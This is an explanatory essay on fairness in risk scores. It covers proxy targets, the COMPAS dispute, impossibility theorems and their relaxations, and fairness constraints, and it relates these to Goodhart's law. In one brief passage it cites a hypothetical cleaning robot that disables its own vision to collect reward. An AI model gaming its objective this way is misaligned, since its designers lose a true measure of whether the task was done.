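# Fairness impossibility theorems and proxy failures as a specification problem, and why they were seldom linked to Goodhart's law

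## Risk scores, targets and three ways an objective can be wrong

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, and institutions use such scores to decide what happens to that person. Judges consult them for the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, banks for the chance that a borrower will default, and hospitals for the chance that a patient will get worse. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 figure that over 60 percent of the US population lives in places whose courts use such tools before trial. Most of these scores come from a statistical model with an objective, which is the quantity its designers chose for it to predict as accurately as possible.

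The specification problem is the difficulty of writing down an objective that captures what its designers want. Two findings about risk scores bear on it. Reasonable definitions of a fair score can contradict one another, and the outcome a model predicts can be a poor stand-in for the outcome people care about. Researchers on AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, met a similar difficulty. One of their names for it was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once the measure itself becomes the target. Researchers in the two fields seem to have rarely cited each other on this point, and whether they had good reason to depends on how alike the difficulties are.

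Fairness researchers come from computer science, statistics, law and the social sciences, and they study decision systems that institutions already use. Typically, these are models that output a number about a person for an official to act on. Alignment researchers study systems that pursue objectives, especially agents, which choose their own actions to earn a reward that designers have defined. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it detects no mess, and so might disable its own vision.

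### From a goal to a decision

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, works through a simple case. A health system runs a programme of extra help for patients whose health is likely to decline. Places are few and expensive, so the health system uses a score to help choose which patients get them.

Managers choose the programme's goal before they use any data. They might want to improve health, avoid expensive hospital stays, or both. They have also already decided to ration places rather than pay for more, and to consider only the patients already on their books. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that technical work on fairness mostly takes the purpose, the population and the available actions as given. Yet a model can serve its purpose well and still be unacceptable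 to anyone who rejects that purpose.

Say the managers want to give the places to the patients who would gain most. Nobody can observe that gain in advance. Social scientists call it a construct, meaning something that people must infer from what they can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, trace two substitutions that designers of such programmes commonly make. The designers assume that the patients with the greatest need for care would benefit most, so they substitute need for benefit. Then they assume that the neediest patients are the ones whose care costs most, so they substitute cost for need. The measurable quantity, together with the assumptions that tie it to the construct, is called an operationalization.

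Future cost is now the target, the recorded outcome that the model will predict (data scientists also say "label"). It is a proxy target because it stands in for something else. Developers use cost because hospital records contain bills but, as Obermeyer and colleagues note, no variable for future health needs. Liu and colleagues warn against attributing the choice to naivety. Health systems collect much of their data to bill insurers, and developers work with the data available. Users of the score may also be unaware of the choice. In a worked example from Obermeyer and colleagues, the head of the team that uses the score believes it predicts "risk", and one has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts total medical spending over the next year. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork inside a corporate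 data science team and found that people negotiate the target during a project, partly to fit the data at hand, and rarely with explicit ethical aims in mind.

Next, the developers gather records of past patients for training. For each patient, X is what the hospital knew at the start of a year (age, diagnoses, earlier bills), and Y is what the patient's care had cost by the end of it. Training adjusts a formula until its output, the score, is close to the average Y among patients with the same X, which statisticians write as E[Y | X]. If the developers record only whether a patient's bills passed some threshold, so that Y is 1 or 0, the score estimates a probability, P(Y = 1 | X). Here too, people choose which past patients to include, which facts about them to use, what kind of formula to fit and what counts as a good fit.

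To act on a score, the hospital also needs a threshold t and a rule that offers a place to everyone whose score exceeds t. When the number of places is fixed, t is the score at which they run out. In other settings, t depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Obermeyer and colleagues contrast the programme with an emergency department, where a quick first look at a patient who turns out to be fine does little harm, but a critical patient may die waiting. Suppose that missing a critical patient is nine times as bad as a needless look. Then staff should call forward anyone whose probability p of being critical satisfies 9p > 1 − p, which means p is above 10 percent. The hospital can estimate p from data, but someone has to judge how much worse one mistake is than the other.

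Somebody then decides what to do with the score. Doctors may overrule it, and officials may disregard it altogether. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot study of a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, in which caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

### Counting the errors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital tests its score on 1,000 of last year's patients, whose bills it already knows, and flags the 160 with the highest scores. "Positive" means only that a patient had the outcome, in this case bills that passed the line.

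| | High bills | Low bills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for extra care | 120 true positives | 40 false positives | 160 |
| Passed over | 80 false negatives | 760 true negatives | 840 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 200 in 1,000, or 20 percent. A false positive is a patient whom the hospital flagged but whose bills stayed low. A false negative is a patient whom the hospital did not flag but whose bills were high. The false positive rate is the 40 false positives divided by all 800 patients with low bills, or 5 percent. The false negative rate is the 80 false negatives divided by all 200 patients with high bills, or 40 percent.

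One can also read along the top row, where 120 of the 160 flagged patients turned out to be expensive, so a flag was right 75 percent of the time. Mitchell and colleagues associate error rates within a column more closely with the perspective of the people the model evaluates, who want to be treated the same as others with the same outcome. They associate the share within a row with the decision-maker, who knows the score but not yet the outcome when choosing.

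All of these figures depend on the columns being correct. A patient with failing kidneys but no insurance or car might see a doctor only once in a year and so have low bills. The model would give her a low score, the hospital would pass her over, and the evaluation would count her as a success, among the 760 true negatives. Ordinary testing would not find her because, as Passi and Barocas explain, developers usually test a model on records with the same kind of label as its training records, so the results show only how well the model predicts that label. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, therefore describe mismeasured proxies as a separate mechanism of algorithmic bias that is harder to detect than others. When the errors in a proxy differ systematically between groups, the target has label bias. Health cost has this bias because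 the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

### Mismatch, breakdown and conflict

Critics may call a score like this biased, or call its objective misspecified, but each term can refer to several faults with different causes and remedies.

The kidney patient was harmed by a mismatched target. Recorded cost already differed from the goal when the developers chose it as the target, before anyone had acted on a score. More data would not have helped her, because it would only have improved the prediction of cost. In her case the mismatch arises because the records depend on who gets care. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives a similar example, a diabetes label that rests on a doctor's diagnosis and so depends on how regularly a person sees a doctor.

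The mismatch can remain even when the records are flawless. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a mid-1990s project in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and others trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those in most danger. One model contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data because doctors tended to give pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressive care, often in intensive care from the start, which kept more of them alive. There is no reason to think that anyone miscounted the deaths. But the doctors needed to know who would be likely to die if every patient received the same care, and the records showed only who died under the care each patient actually received. Tal calls this mismatch target specification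 bias. A hospital that followed the rule would have given patients with asthma lower priority for admission.

A measure can also be accurate at first and become less so once it guides decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal to allocate donor kidneys by a score called LYFT, for Life Years from Transplant, which predicted how long a patient would live after the operation. Younger patients would tend to score higher, so patients whose kidneys failed early would have had a better chance of a transplant. This would have given patients with weak kidneys less reason to look after them, and planners rejected the proposal partly on that ground. Even if the records behind such a score contain no errors, the link between measure and goal weakens once people have a reason to change their behaviour to raise a score. Similarly, in the hospital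 programme, a clinic that worked out how the score behaves could order extra tests for the patients it wanted to place, and bills would then reflect need even less well.

This is breakdown under optimization, the situation Goodhart's law describes. It requires an optimizer, which may be a patient, a clinic or the AI system itself. It is also harder to catch in advance than a mismatch. A hospital that doubts its target can check for a mismatch by comparing last year's bills with a better record of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses each patient had. But it can seldom predict from last year's records how people or machines will affect a measure once a great deal depends on it.

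Goals can conflict even when everything is measured perfectly. Suppose the programme has one place left. Patient A has a 60 percent chance of an emergency admission without the place and a 55 percent chance with it. For patient B, the chances are 30 percent and 10 percent. A is at greater risk, but the place would lower B's risk by 20 percentage points and A's by only 5. A hospital that wants to help the patients at greatest risk and also prevent as many emergencies as it can cannot do both with one place.

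Liu and colleagues find this tension in American guidance on supervised release, in which defendants await trial at home under conditions ranging from electronic monitoring to counselling. Some of the guidance directs scarce support to the people whom courts consider least likely to succeed. Other guidance focuses on results and calls for the lightest conditions that will reasonably secure court appearance and public safety. The two approaches can select different people if those at highest risk are not those whom supervision helps most.

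The hospital can decide how to weigh danger against gain and give that weighting to its developers as a clear objective. Someone with a reasonable aim could still call it the wrong objective, and as Mitchell and colleagues remark, more data do not resolve such disagreements. Definitions of fairness can also conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that three natural conditions on a risk score cannot all hold at once except in special cases.

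One way to separate the faults is to imagine that the hospital has an exact measure of how much each patient would benefit, and that nobody can tamper with it. This removes the mismatch and stops clinics from pushing their own patients forward. A and B still compete for the last place, because the hospital also cares about danger.

Real systems can have all of these faults at once. Wang and colleagues examined eight consequential uses of prediction, including tools for pretrial detention, hiring, lending and medical risk. They treated mismatched targets, unequal performance between groups and Goodhart's law as separate objections, and found concrete or partial evidence for each objection in all eight uses. Under Goodhart's law, however, they considered only people who adapt their behaviour to a score. Amodei and colleagues applied the law to a measure that stops reflecting success at the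 designer's task when a strong optimizer, in their case the trained system, has it as an objective. The use of the same term in both fields is therefore weak evidence that they were working on the same problem. Whether they were depends on which of these faults the fairness findings describe and which ones alignment researchers meant.

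## Why calibration and balanced errors cannot both hold

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk score used across the country was biased against Black defendants. A company called Northpointe derived the score, COMPAS, from 137 questions about each defendant. The exact calculation was proprietary, so ProPublica's reporters tested the score by comparing it with later arrest records.

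According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for Broward County, Florida, kept those from the pretrial stage, and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. They treated defendants as flagged if they scored 5 or more out of 10, which Northpointe labelled medium or high risk. They counted defendants as recidivists if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and a few other minor matters.

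| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as lower risk. In *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's main article, the reporters acknowledged that the tool made mistakes at roughly the same rate in both groups, but objected that the kind of mistake differed.

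Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test, and that a flag should imply the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS did well by this criterion, called predictive parity, as the last row of ProPublica's own figures suggests. Other critics of the article preferred calibration, which applies the same idea to each score instead of to the flag. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked all of these criteria on the Broward data. She found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and met predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher, but that its error rates differed between the groups across the range of cutoffs.

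ProPublica answered that things look very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals. By then the two sides hardly disagreed about the numbers, but ProPublica had compared people with the same outcome, while Northpointe had compared people with the same flag. Several groups of researchers proved at about the same time that when base rates differ, no tool can satisfy both sides unless it predicts perfectly.

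### The theorem and its proof

Kleinberg and colleagues stated the conflict for scores. Their three conditions, in which positives are again the people who have the outcome, are:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share s of the people with score s are positives.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.

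Both conditions are easy to justify. If a score is not calibrated within groups, the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group, which gives a judge a reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently by race. Without balance for the negative class, defendants who would not reoffend get higher scores on average in one group than in the other, though they have done nothing to warrant it.

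In the proof, p is a group's base rate, x is the average score of its negatives and y is the average score of its positives. The first of the proof's two steps shows that calibration makes the group's average score equal to p. If 50 people have a score of 0.4, calibration means that 20 of them are positives, and their scores also add up to 50 × 0.4 = 20. The same is true at every other score, so the group's scores add up to its number of positives. Dividing both by the group's size gives an average score of p.

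Second, one can work out the same average from the two classes. A share 1 − p of the group has an average score of x and a share p has an average score of y, so

(1 − p)x + py = p.

Rearranging gives x = p(1 + x − y). The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, while p differs. The equation can hold for two different values of p only if the bracket is zero, which makes x = 0 and therefore y = 1. Because all scores lie between 0 and 1, these averages are possible only if every negative scored 0 and every positive scored 1, which requires a perfect predictor.

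If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and many pairs of x and y work. The simplest solution gives everyone the score p, which satisfies all three conditions but does not distinguish between people. A more informative score sometimes satisfies them too. However, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even with equal base rates, the most accurate score may violate the balance conditions, and a designer who insists on balance must then accept a less accurate one.

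The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a panel of human experts as much as to software. It also applies outside criminal justice. Suppose more women than men carry some disease. Any test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must then misstate the chances for at least one sex, or give one sex a higher average score among carriers or among non-carriers. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace conflicts of this kind to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all hold.

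### The conflict in counts

Courts often act on a flag, and Chouldechova's version of the result is easier to apply to flags. It uses the base rate p, the false positive rate FPR, the false negative rate FNR, and the positive predictive value PPV, which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Predictive parity means PPV is the same in every group.

Take a group of N people. It has pN positives, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For each of these correct flags there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N negatives gives

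FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR).

The identity holds for any table of counts in which the tool flags at least one positive. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 300 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 150 | 90 |
| Correct flags (70% of positives) | 105 | 63 |
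| All flags (correct flags are 60% of them) | 175 | 105 |
| False flags | 70 | 42 |
| Negatives | 150 | 210 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20% |

If PPV and the share of positives caught are the same in both groups, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate. It has proportionally more positives to catch, which means more false flags, and fewer negatives among whom those flags are divided.

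By the same arithmetic, the difference in base rates can account for most of the gap ProPublica found in false positive rates. Over all defendants, the reporters measured a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 37.4 percent. If COMPAS had performed at those levels in both groups, its false positive rates would have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white ones. The actual rates were 45 and 23 percent.

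Even so, arithmetic did not force this particular pattern of errors on Northpointe. With a PPV of 0.61 in both groups, the identity also allows a false positive rate of 30 percent in both. The tool would then have to miss about 56 percent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested and 28 percent of the white ones. Some imbalance is unavoidable, but which group bears it, and in which kind of error, depends on the tool's design and threshold.

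Moving a single cutoff for everyone is unlikely to balance the error rates. Chouldechova still found a significant imbalance at a cutoff of 7, which some critics suggested because they thought ProPublica's was too low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation of 20,000 people in two equal groups, with base rates of 50 and 30 percent and a score that is calibrated by construction. The gap in error rates did not close at any cutoff.

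### True probabilities and recorded outcomes

Better models would not resolve the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions clash even when the tool gives the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of facts on record, which no real tool does.

Suppose that everyone in two groups of 600 has a true chance of either 80 or 20 percent of the predicted outcome, and that each person's score equals that chance.

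| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with an 80% chance | 300 | 100 |
| People with a 20% chance | 300 | 500 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Average score of positives | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Every score here is correct, yet neither class is balanced. In the second group, 100 of the 180 positives come from the large pool of people whose chance was only 20 percent, so positives there tend to have low scores. In the first group, only 60 of the 300 positives have scores that low. More records of the same kind would not help, because the scores are already correct. New facts about people could reduce the imbalance if they moved the probabilities closer to 0 or 1, but it would disappear only if the outcome became certain. COMPAS was far from that certainty. ProPublica found that it correctly ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants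 about 64 percent of the time.

The theorem also takes the recorded outcome as given. A positive is anyone recorded as one, which in Broward County meant anyone with a new arrest. Arrest is a contestable measure of crime, and ProPublica quotes earlier researchers who suspected that bias in the justice system distorts figures on reoffending. The proof holds whether or not they were right. A score could satisfy all three conditions for arrests and violate them for crimes.

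According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's two-year dataset wrongly included some recidivists, which raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The base rates of 51 and 39 percent are therefore probably too high. The error affects predictive values, because these depend on the ratio of recidivists to non-recidivists. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated within only one of those groups, so the correction changes ProPublica's main finding, which concerns error rates, less than it changes the predictive values that Northpointe's criterion uses.

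The theorem therefore describes a conflict between goals, like the one in the hospital example when patients A and B competed for the last place.

### When nearly equal is good enough

Few people would object to a difference of half a percentage point, so much depends on whether the conflict survives when the conditions need hold only approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that it does. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or positives in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

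f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

At ε = 1 percent, f is about 0.105, so either the base rates must be within 10.5 percentage points of each other or positives must score almost 0.9 on average. At ε = 5 percent, f is 0.32, and the result rules out much less.

Matsui Smola and Smola give a simpler bound. If a score is calibrated and neither class average differs between the groups by more than d, the average distance between people's scores and their outcomes (0 or 1) is at most d divided by the gap in base rates. In Broward County the gap was 12 points, so a calibrated score with an average distance of 0.4 would have to leave a difference of about 5 points or more in at least one class. Whether a tolerance is generous or strict depends on how it compares with the base-rate gap. Their argument also shows that the conflict remains under a weaker form of calibration, due to Stewart and colleagues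 in 2024, which allows a group's average score to differ from its base rate as long as the difference is the same in both groups.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turn the inequality into an exact equation. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. For a yes-or-no outcome, a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the imbalance in each class then equals

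(mean squared error) × (group 1's share of positives − group 1's share of negatives).

They call this product the total unfairness budget. In the example with chances of 80 and 20 percent, the mean squared error is 0.16. The first group makes up 62.5 percent of the positives and 41.7 percent of the negatives, so the budget is about 0.033. Because the score is calibrated in both groups, imbalance accounts for all of it. The original theorem follows because if every violation is zero, the product must also be zero, which requires either no error or equal base rates.

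Accuracy looks better under this equation than in the usual discussion of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data with more and more features, the error and the budget fell together. But the budget is a net sum, so violations in opposite directions cancel, and a small total may hide two large violations. The weights that make the equation hold also need not match how much anyone cares about each violation.

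Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that two groups could have at various base rates. When all three measures had to be equal across the groups, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When each measure could differ by up to 10 points, they found 199,314. A tolerance of 5 points left many combinations if the base rates were less than 20 points apart, especially if both were near 50 percent.

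Broward County falls within that range. The identity allows, for example, a PPV of 64 percent and an FNR of 60 percent for Black defendants, and a PPV of 59 percent and an FNR of 55 percent for white defendants. The false positive rates would then be about 24 and 20 percent, so no gap between the groups would exceed 5 points. But the tool would miss more than half of the people later rearrested.

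Bell and colleagues also tested real data, covering 16 prediction tasks in five datasets. For each task they looked for a set of people whose selection would meet the relaxed criteria with 30 percent of the choices wrong. Among Ukrainian students taking a mathematics exam, where the rural and urban base rates were 40 and 28 percent, such sets existed for selections of anywhere from 5 to 90 percent of the students. For the German exam, with base rates of 27 and 9 percent, there were none. The search used the students' actual results, whereas a working model would have to find a suitable set from information available beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that near-equality is often arithmetically possible, but not that developers can achieve it.

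### Changing what the theorem holds fixed

Other researchers keep the criteria exact and change the setting, for example by requiring calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decisions based on it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) considers a calibrated score that goes to a separate decision-maker, whose decisions can still have equal error rates. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. In the first group, 450 people receive a score of 0.78, of whom 350 are positives, and the rest score 0.27. In the second, 350 people receive a score of 0.6, of whom 210 are positives, and the rest score 0.14. The scores are calibrated (up to rounding), and a decision-maker who flags everyone above 0.5 flags 70 percent of positives and 20 percent of negatives in both groups.

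This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' result because the average scores within each class still differ between the groups. It is also consistent with Chouldechova's result, because 78 percent of the flags are correct in the first group and only 60 percent in the second. The flags fail Northpointe's criterion even though the underlying score is calibrated.

Decisions based on calibrated scores can violate predictive parity even when no one is trying to equalise errors. Suppose a court flags 40 people in each group, all with correct scores above 0.5. In one group, 30 have a 90 percent risk and 10 have a 60 percent risk, and in the other group the numbers are reversed. The flags are then right 82.5 percent of the time in the first group and 67.5 percent in the second. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives the most accurate way to turn calibrated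 scores into yes-or-no decisions that satisfy predictive parity, using some randomisation. It also gives the rule that comes closest to equal error rates while keeping predictive parity, though in general that rule cannot make the error rates equal.

Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict between calibration and balanced errors can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. In their example, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether it lies above or below one half, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. One group makes up 90 percent of the people in the upper half and 10 percent of those in the lower half, and within each half group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The model is imperfect and the groups' average outcomes are far apart, at 0.7 and 0.3. Yet people who receive the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups, and people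 with the same outcome always receive the same prediction. This works because the model's errors all lie within a half, where the groups do not differ. The impossibility returns under some further conditions, for example if the group's share rises steadily with the outcome and the predictions vary less than the outcomes do. The example is contrived, but it shows that one cannot apply the theorem to scores that predict, say, medical spending in dollars without checking those conditions.

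Adding criteria makes the conflict worse. When base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot also satisfy demographic parity, in the form of equal average scores, because each group's average score equals its base rate. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. If the groups' data differ in any way, a model can pass every test on the list and fail another, even when the base rates are equal. This result relies on a very demanding idea of fairness, since any difference in the data counts against the model, and the failed test may be one that nobody has a reason to care about.

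Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question whether base rates are fixed. If people can choose whether to comply with a rule, the share who comply depends partly on what happens to those the tool flags. Their scheme first randomises some decisions so that both groups have the same true and false positive rates. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until the same share of each complies. Once the base rates are equal, Chouldechova's identity gives equal predictive values too, which removes the conflict. The scheme would not help with carriers of a disease, because they cannot choose whether to carry it. Where it does work, two people with the same flag may pay different fines because they belong to different groups.

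## Choosing one fairness criterion and enforcing it

Designers who cannot satisfy every fairness criterion at once can pick one and add it to the objective as a constraint. They then aim for the most accurate predictions that keep a gap between groups, such as the difference in approval rates or error rates, below a set limit. They can do this by altering the training data, building the limit into the training procedure, or changing how the trained model's scores are used.

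### Adjusting a finished score

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a method that adjusts only the decisions. For example, a bank might have a score for how likely each applicant is to repay a loan, in which case the positives are the people who repay.

The bank needs to know the score, group and outcome of each person in a set of past applicants, but it does not need to see inside the model. For every possible threshold, the bank calculates what share of each group's repayers it would approve (the true positive rate) and what share of the group's defaulters it would approve (the false positive rate). Plotting the first rate against the second gives an ROC curve for each group. The higher the curve, the better the score separates repayers from defaulters in that group.

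If the bank chooses equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues define it, repayers need only have the same chance of a loan in every group. The bank can achieve this with one threshold per group and search for the most profitable set of thresholds. Error-rate balance, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. Every group must then be at the same point on the ROC plot, and the groups' curves may not cross at a useful point.

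The method gets around this with a lottery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score works less well for group B, where the bank approves 70 percent of repayers and 30 percent of defaulters. In group A, a threshold that let through the same 30 percent of defaulters would approve 85 percent of repayers. To match B, the bank uses two thresholds for A. The strict one approves 60 percent of repayers and 10 percent of defaulters, and the lenient one approves 100 and 90 percent. If the bank applies the lenient threshold to a random quarter of group A and the strict one to everyone else, it approves

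- 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 100 = 70 percent of A's repayers, and
- 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 90 = 30 percent of A's defaulters.

In A, everyone who scores above the strict threshold gets a loan, those below the lenient threshold don't, and those in between have a one in four chance of getting one.

The method produces a rule that makes a decision from a person's score and group. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is as accurate as the data allow, the best rule of this kind does at least as well as any other rule that meets the criterion. They tested the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming a lender that profits from anyone with at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. They measured the cost in profit rather than accuracy.

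| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Error-rate balance | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one score threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would have repaid. Enforcing equal opportunity removed that difference and reduced the lender's profit by about 7 percent. Enforcing error-rate balance reduced profit by more than twice as much because the lender could no longer benefit from the score's greater accuracy for white applicants.

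A method that uses only scores, groups and outcomes cannot reveal why the groups differ. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary lending cases. In one, the most accurate score depends partly on race, or on a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it depends only on wealth, which determines repayment but is unevenly spread between races. The statistics on score, group and outcome are identical in both cases, although only the first looks like racial profiling. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommended their criterion as a way to flag problems for closer examination, and said that meeting it does not prove a system fair.

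### From a measure to a constraint

Enforcing a fairness criterion requires a stronger assumption than using it to look for problems. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that anyone who turns a fairness measure into a constraint must assume an exception to the law. The measure must still track fairness after developers have built a model to satisfy it.

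To work out what a measure should track, they extend a framework by Hertweck and colleagues, which follows inequality through a chain of "spaces". Hiring is one of their examples.

| Space | In hiring | What can distort the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | A person's innate capacity to become good at the job | Life's bias, such as unequal schooling |
| Construct | How good the person actually is | Measurement bias, such as prejudiced appraisals |
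| Observed | Recorded appraisal scores | Technical bias, such as a model that is less accurate for one group |
| Decision | The prediction, and so who gets an interview | Unequal utility, such as an interview being worth more to someone without a job |
| Utility | How much the person gains or loses | |

Hertweck and colleagues' chain ended with the decision. Weerts and colleagues added utility to it because the same decision can help one person and hurt another. For example, a loan can help a borrower who can repay it but hurt one who cannot.

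The right criterion depends on where the inequality arises. If two groups have equal potential, injustice has held one of them back, and every applicant would benefit from an interview, there is an argument for demographic parity. If the appraisals are prejudiced, error rates calculated from them are not a useful test of fairness. If the model is simply less accurate for one group, error-rate balance is a reasonable thing to measure. A designer cannot determine from the data which of these situations applies.

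Even a well-chosen criterion can fail as a constraint. Weerts and colleagues describe a disease whose preventive treatment has severe side effects. The disease is equally common in two groups, but people in the first more often have no symptoms, so doctors miss more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 people, of whom 100 will develop the disease, and that doctors treat 50 people in the first group and 100 in the second. For demographic parity, the hospital must treat 50 more people in the first group, and it has no evidence about which of the remaining 950 to pick.

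| | First group, before | First group, after | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People treated | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Treated who needed it | 40 | about 43 | 80 |
| Treated who did not | 10 | about 57 | 20 |

The hospital now treats 10 percent of each group, as the constraint requires. But it still reaches only about half as many of the people who need treatment in the first group, and it exposes 47 more healthy people there to the side effects.

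The unequal treatment rates were a useful warning because the disease is equally common in both groups, so a model that served them equally well would have treated them at equal rates. But a model can also reach equal rates without serving the groups equally well. Weerts made the same point about hiring in an April 2026 interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. There are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and many have little to do with the reason for wanting equal numbers.

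This is a broad reading of Goodhart's law, because nobody in the example games the measure and treatment rates were arguably a poor proxy for benefit from the start.

### Levelling down

In the bank example, error-rate balance cut the approval rate of group A's repayers from 85 to 70 percent without helping group B. Philosophers call this levelling down. It is an old objection to egalitarianism that people can be made equal by making the better-off worse off, without helping anyone. Weerts and colleagues explain that the method cannot avoid this when a score is less accurate for one group, because moving a threshold does not make the score more informative. The error rates can therefore be equalized only at the level of the group for which the score is less accurate.

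The objection is weaker when places are scarce. If an employer has ten interviews and passes over a good candidate from one group, someone else gets the interview, perhaps someone from a group that employers have long excluded. By contrast, failing to diagnose a sick patient in one group doesn't free up anything for patients in the other.

The lottery is also hard to defend to the people in it. Two applicants with identical records can get different answers, and the bank cannot give either of them a reason. Hardt and colleagues confine the lottery to people whose scores fall between the two thresholds, but Weerts and colleagues point out that nothing limits how far apart the thresholds can be, so it can include people who are not borderline cases. In the bank example, 40 percent of A's repayers and 80 percent of its defaulters fall between the thresholds.

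### When members of every group lose

Sharad Goel of Harvard University, Sam Corbett-Davies and others have argued that common fairness constraints can make members of every group worse off, including the groups they are meant to protect. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Goel and three other researchers illustrate this with screening for type 2 diabetes. Early diagnosis helps, but the test has costs, such as a lost day's pay. They assume that testing is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5 percent, and they estimate risk from age, body mass index and race, using survey data on 18,000 American adults.

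If doctors screen everyone whose diabetes risk is above 1.5 percent, they test 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of white patients. They miss fewer than 0.1 percent of the Asian patients who have diabetes and 1.7 percent of the white patients who do. This violates both demographic parity and error-rate balance, though every patient gets the decision that is best for them. Doctors need a separate threshold for each group to satisfy either criterion.

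| Rule | Threshold for white patients | Threshold for Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best decision for each patient | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Equal screening rates | about 1% | about 2.5% |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% |

With either pair of separate thresholds, white patients with a 1.2 percent risk take a test that is not worthwhile for them, and Asian patients with a 2 percent risk miss a test that would be. This happens because these rates are averages over whole groups, so they depend on how many people are far above or below the threshold, while changing the threshold affects only the people near it. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

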